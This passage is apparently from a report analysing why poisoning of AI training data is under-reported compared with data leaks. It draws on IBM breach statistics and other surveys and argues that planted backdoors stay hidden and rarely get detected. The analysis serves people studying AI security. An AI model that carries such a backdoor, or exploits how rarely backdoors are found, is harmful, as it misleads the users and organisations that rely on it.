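A detection gap of that size is quite plausible. In the same study, organisations' own security teams discovered half of all breaches, outsiders with no ill intent discovered 31%, and attackers disclosed 19%. Attackers announce a theft because they want a ransom, and outsiders may find stolen records for sale. Someone who has planted a backdoor has a strong reason to keep it secret, and a customer who gets one wrong answer is unlikely to suspect the training data. Detection is therefore left to the organisation's own team,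 and IBM found that only 30% of organisations had robust checks on their training data.

IBM also undercounts poisonings because it studied only organisations that had suffered a data breach. A company whose poisoned model misled customers without exposing any records would not have been in the sample.

Legal duties to report leaks probably explain a good part of the contrast in the news, because they affect which cases become public, but little of the contrast in surveys. Ponemon's interviewees described breaches their organisations already knew about, and didn't need a legal duty to do so. The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues was also voluntary, and its ratio of data breaches to poisonings was lower still, at six to two.

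However, leaks also go unnoticed, particularly from personal chatbot accounts. The number of organisations with shadow AI incidents in IBM's studies rose from about 120 to about 259 in a year. Some of that increase is surely due to growing use of AI, but companies have also had more reason to look for shadow AI. Better detection would raise the counts of both poisonings and leaks.
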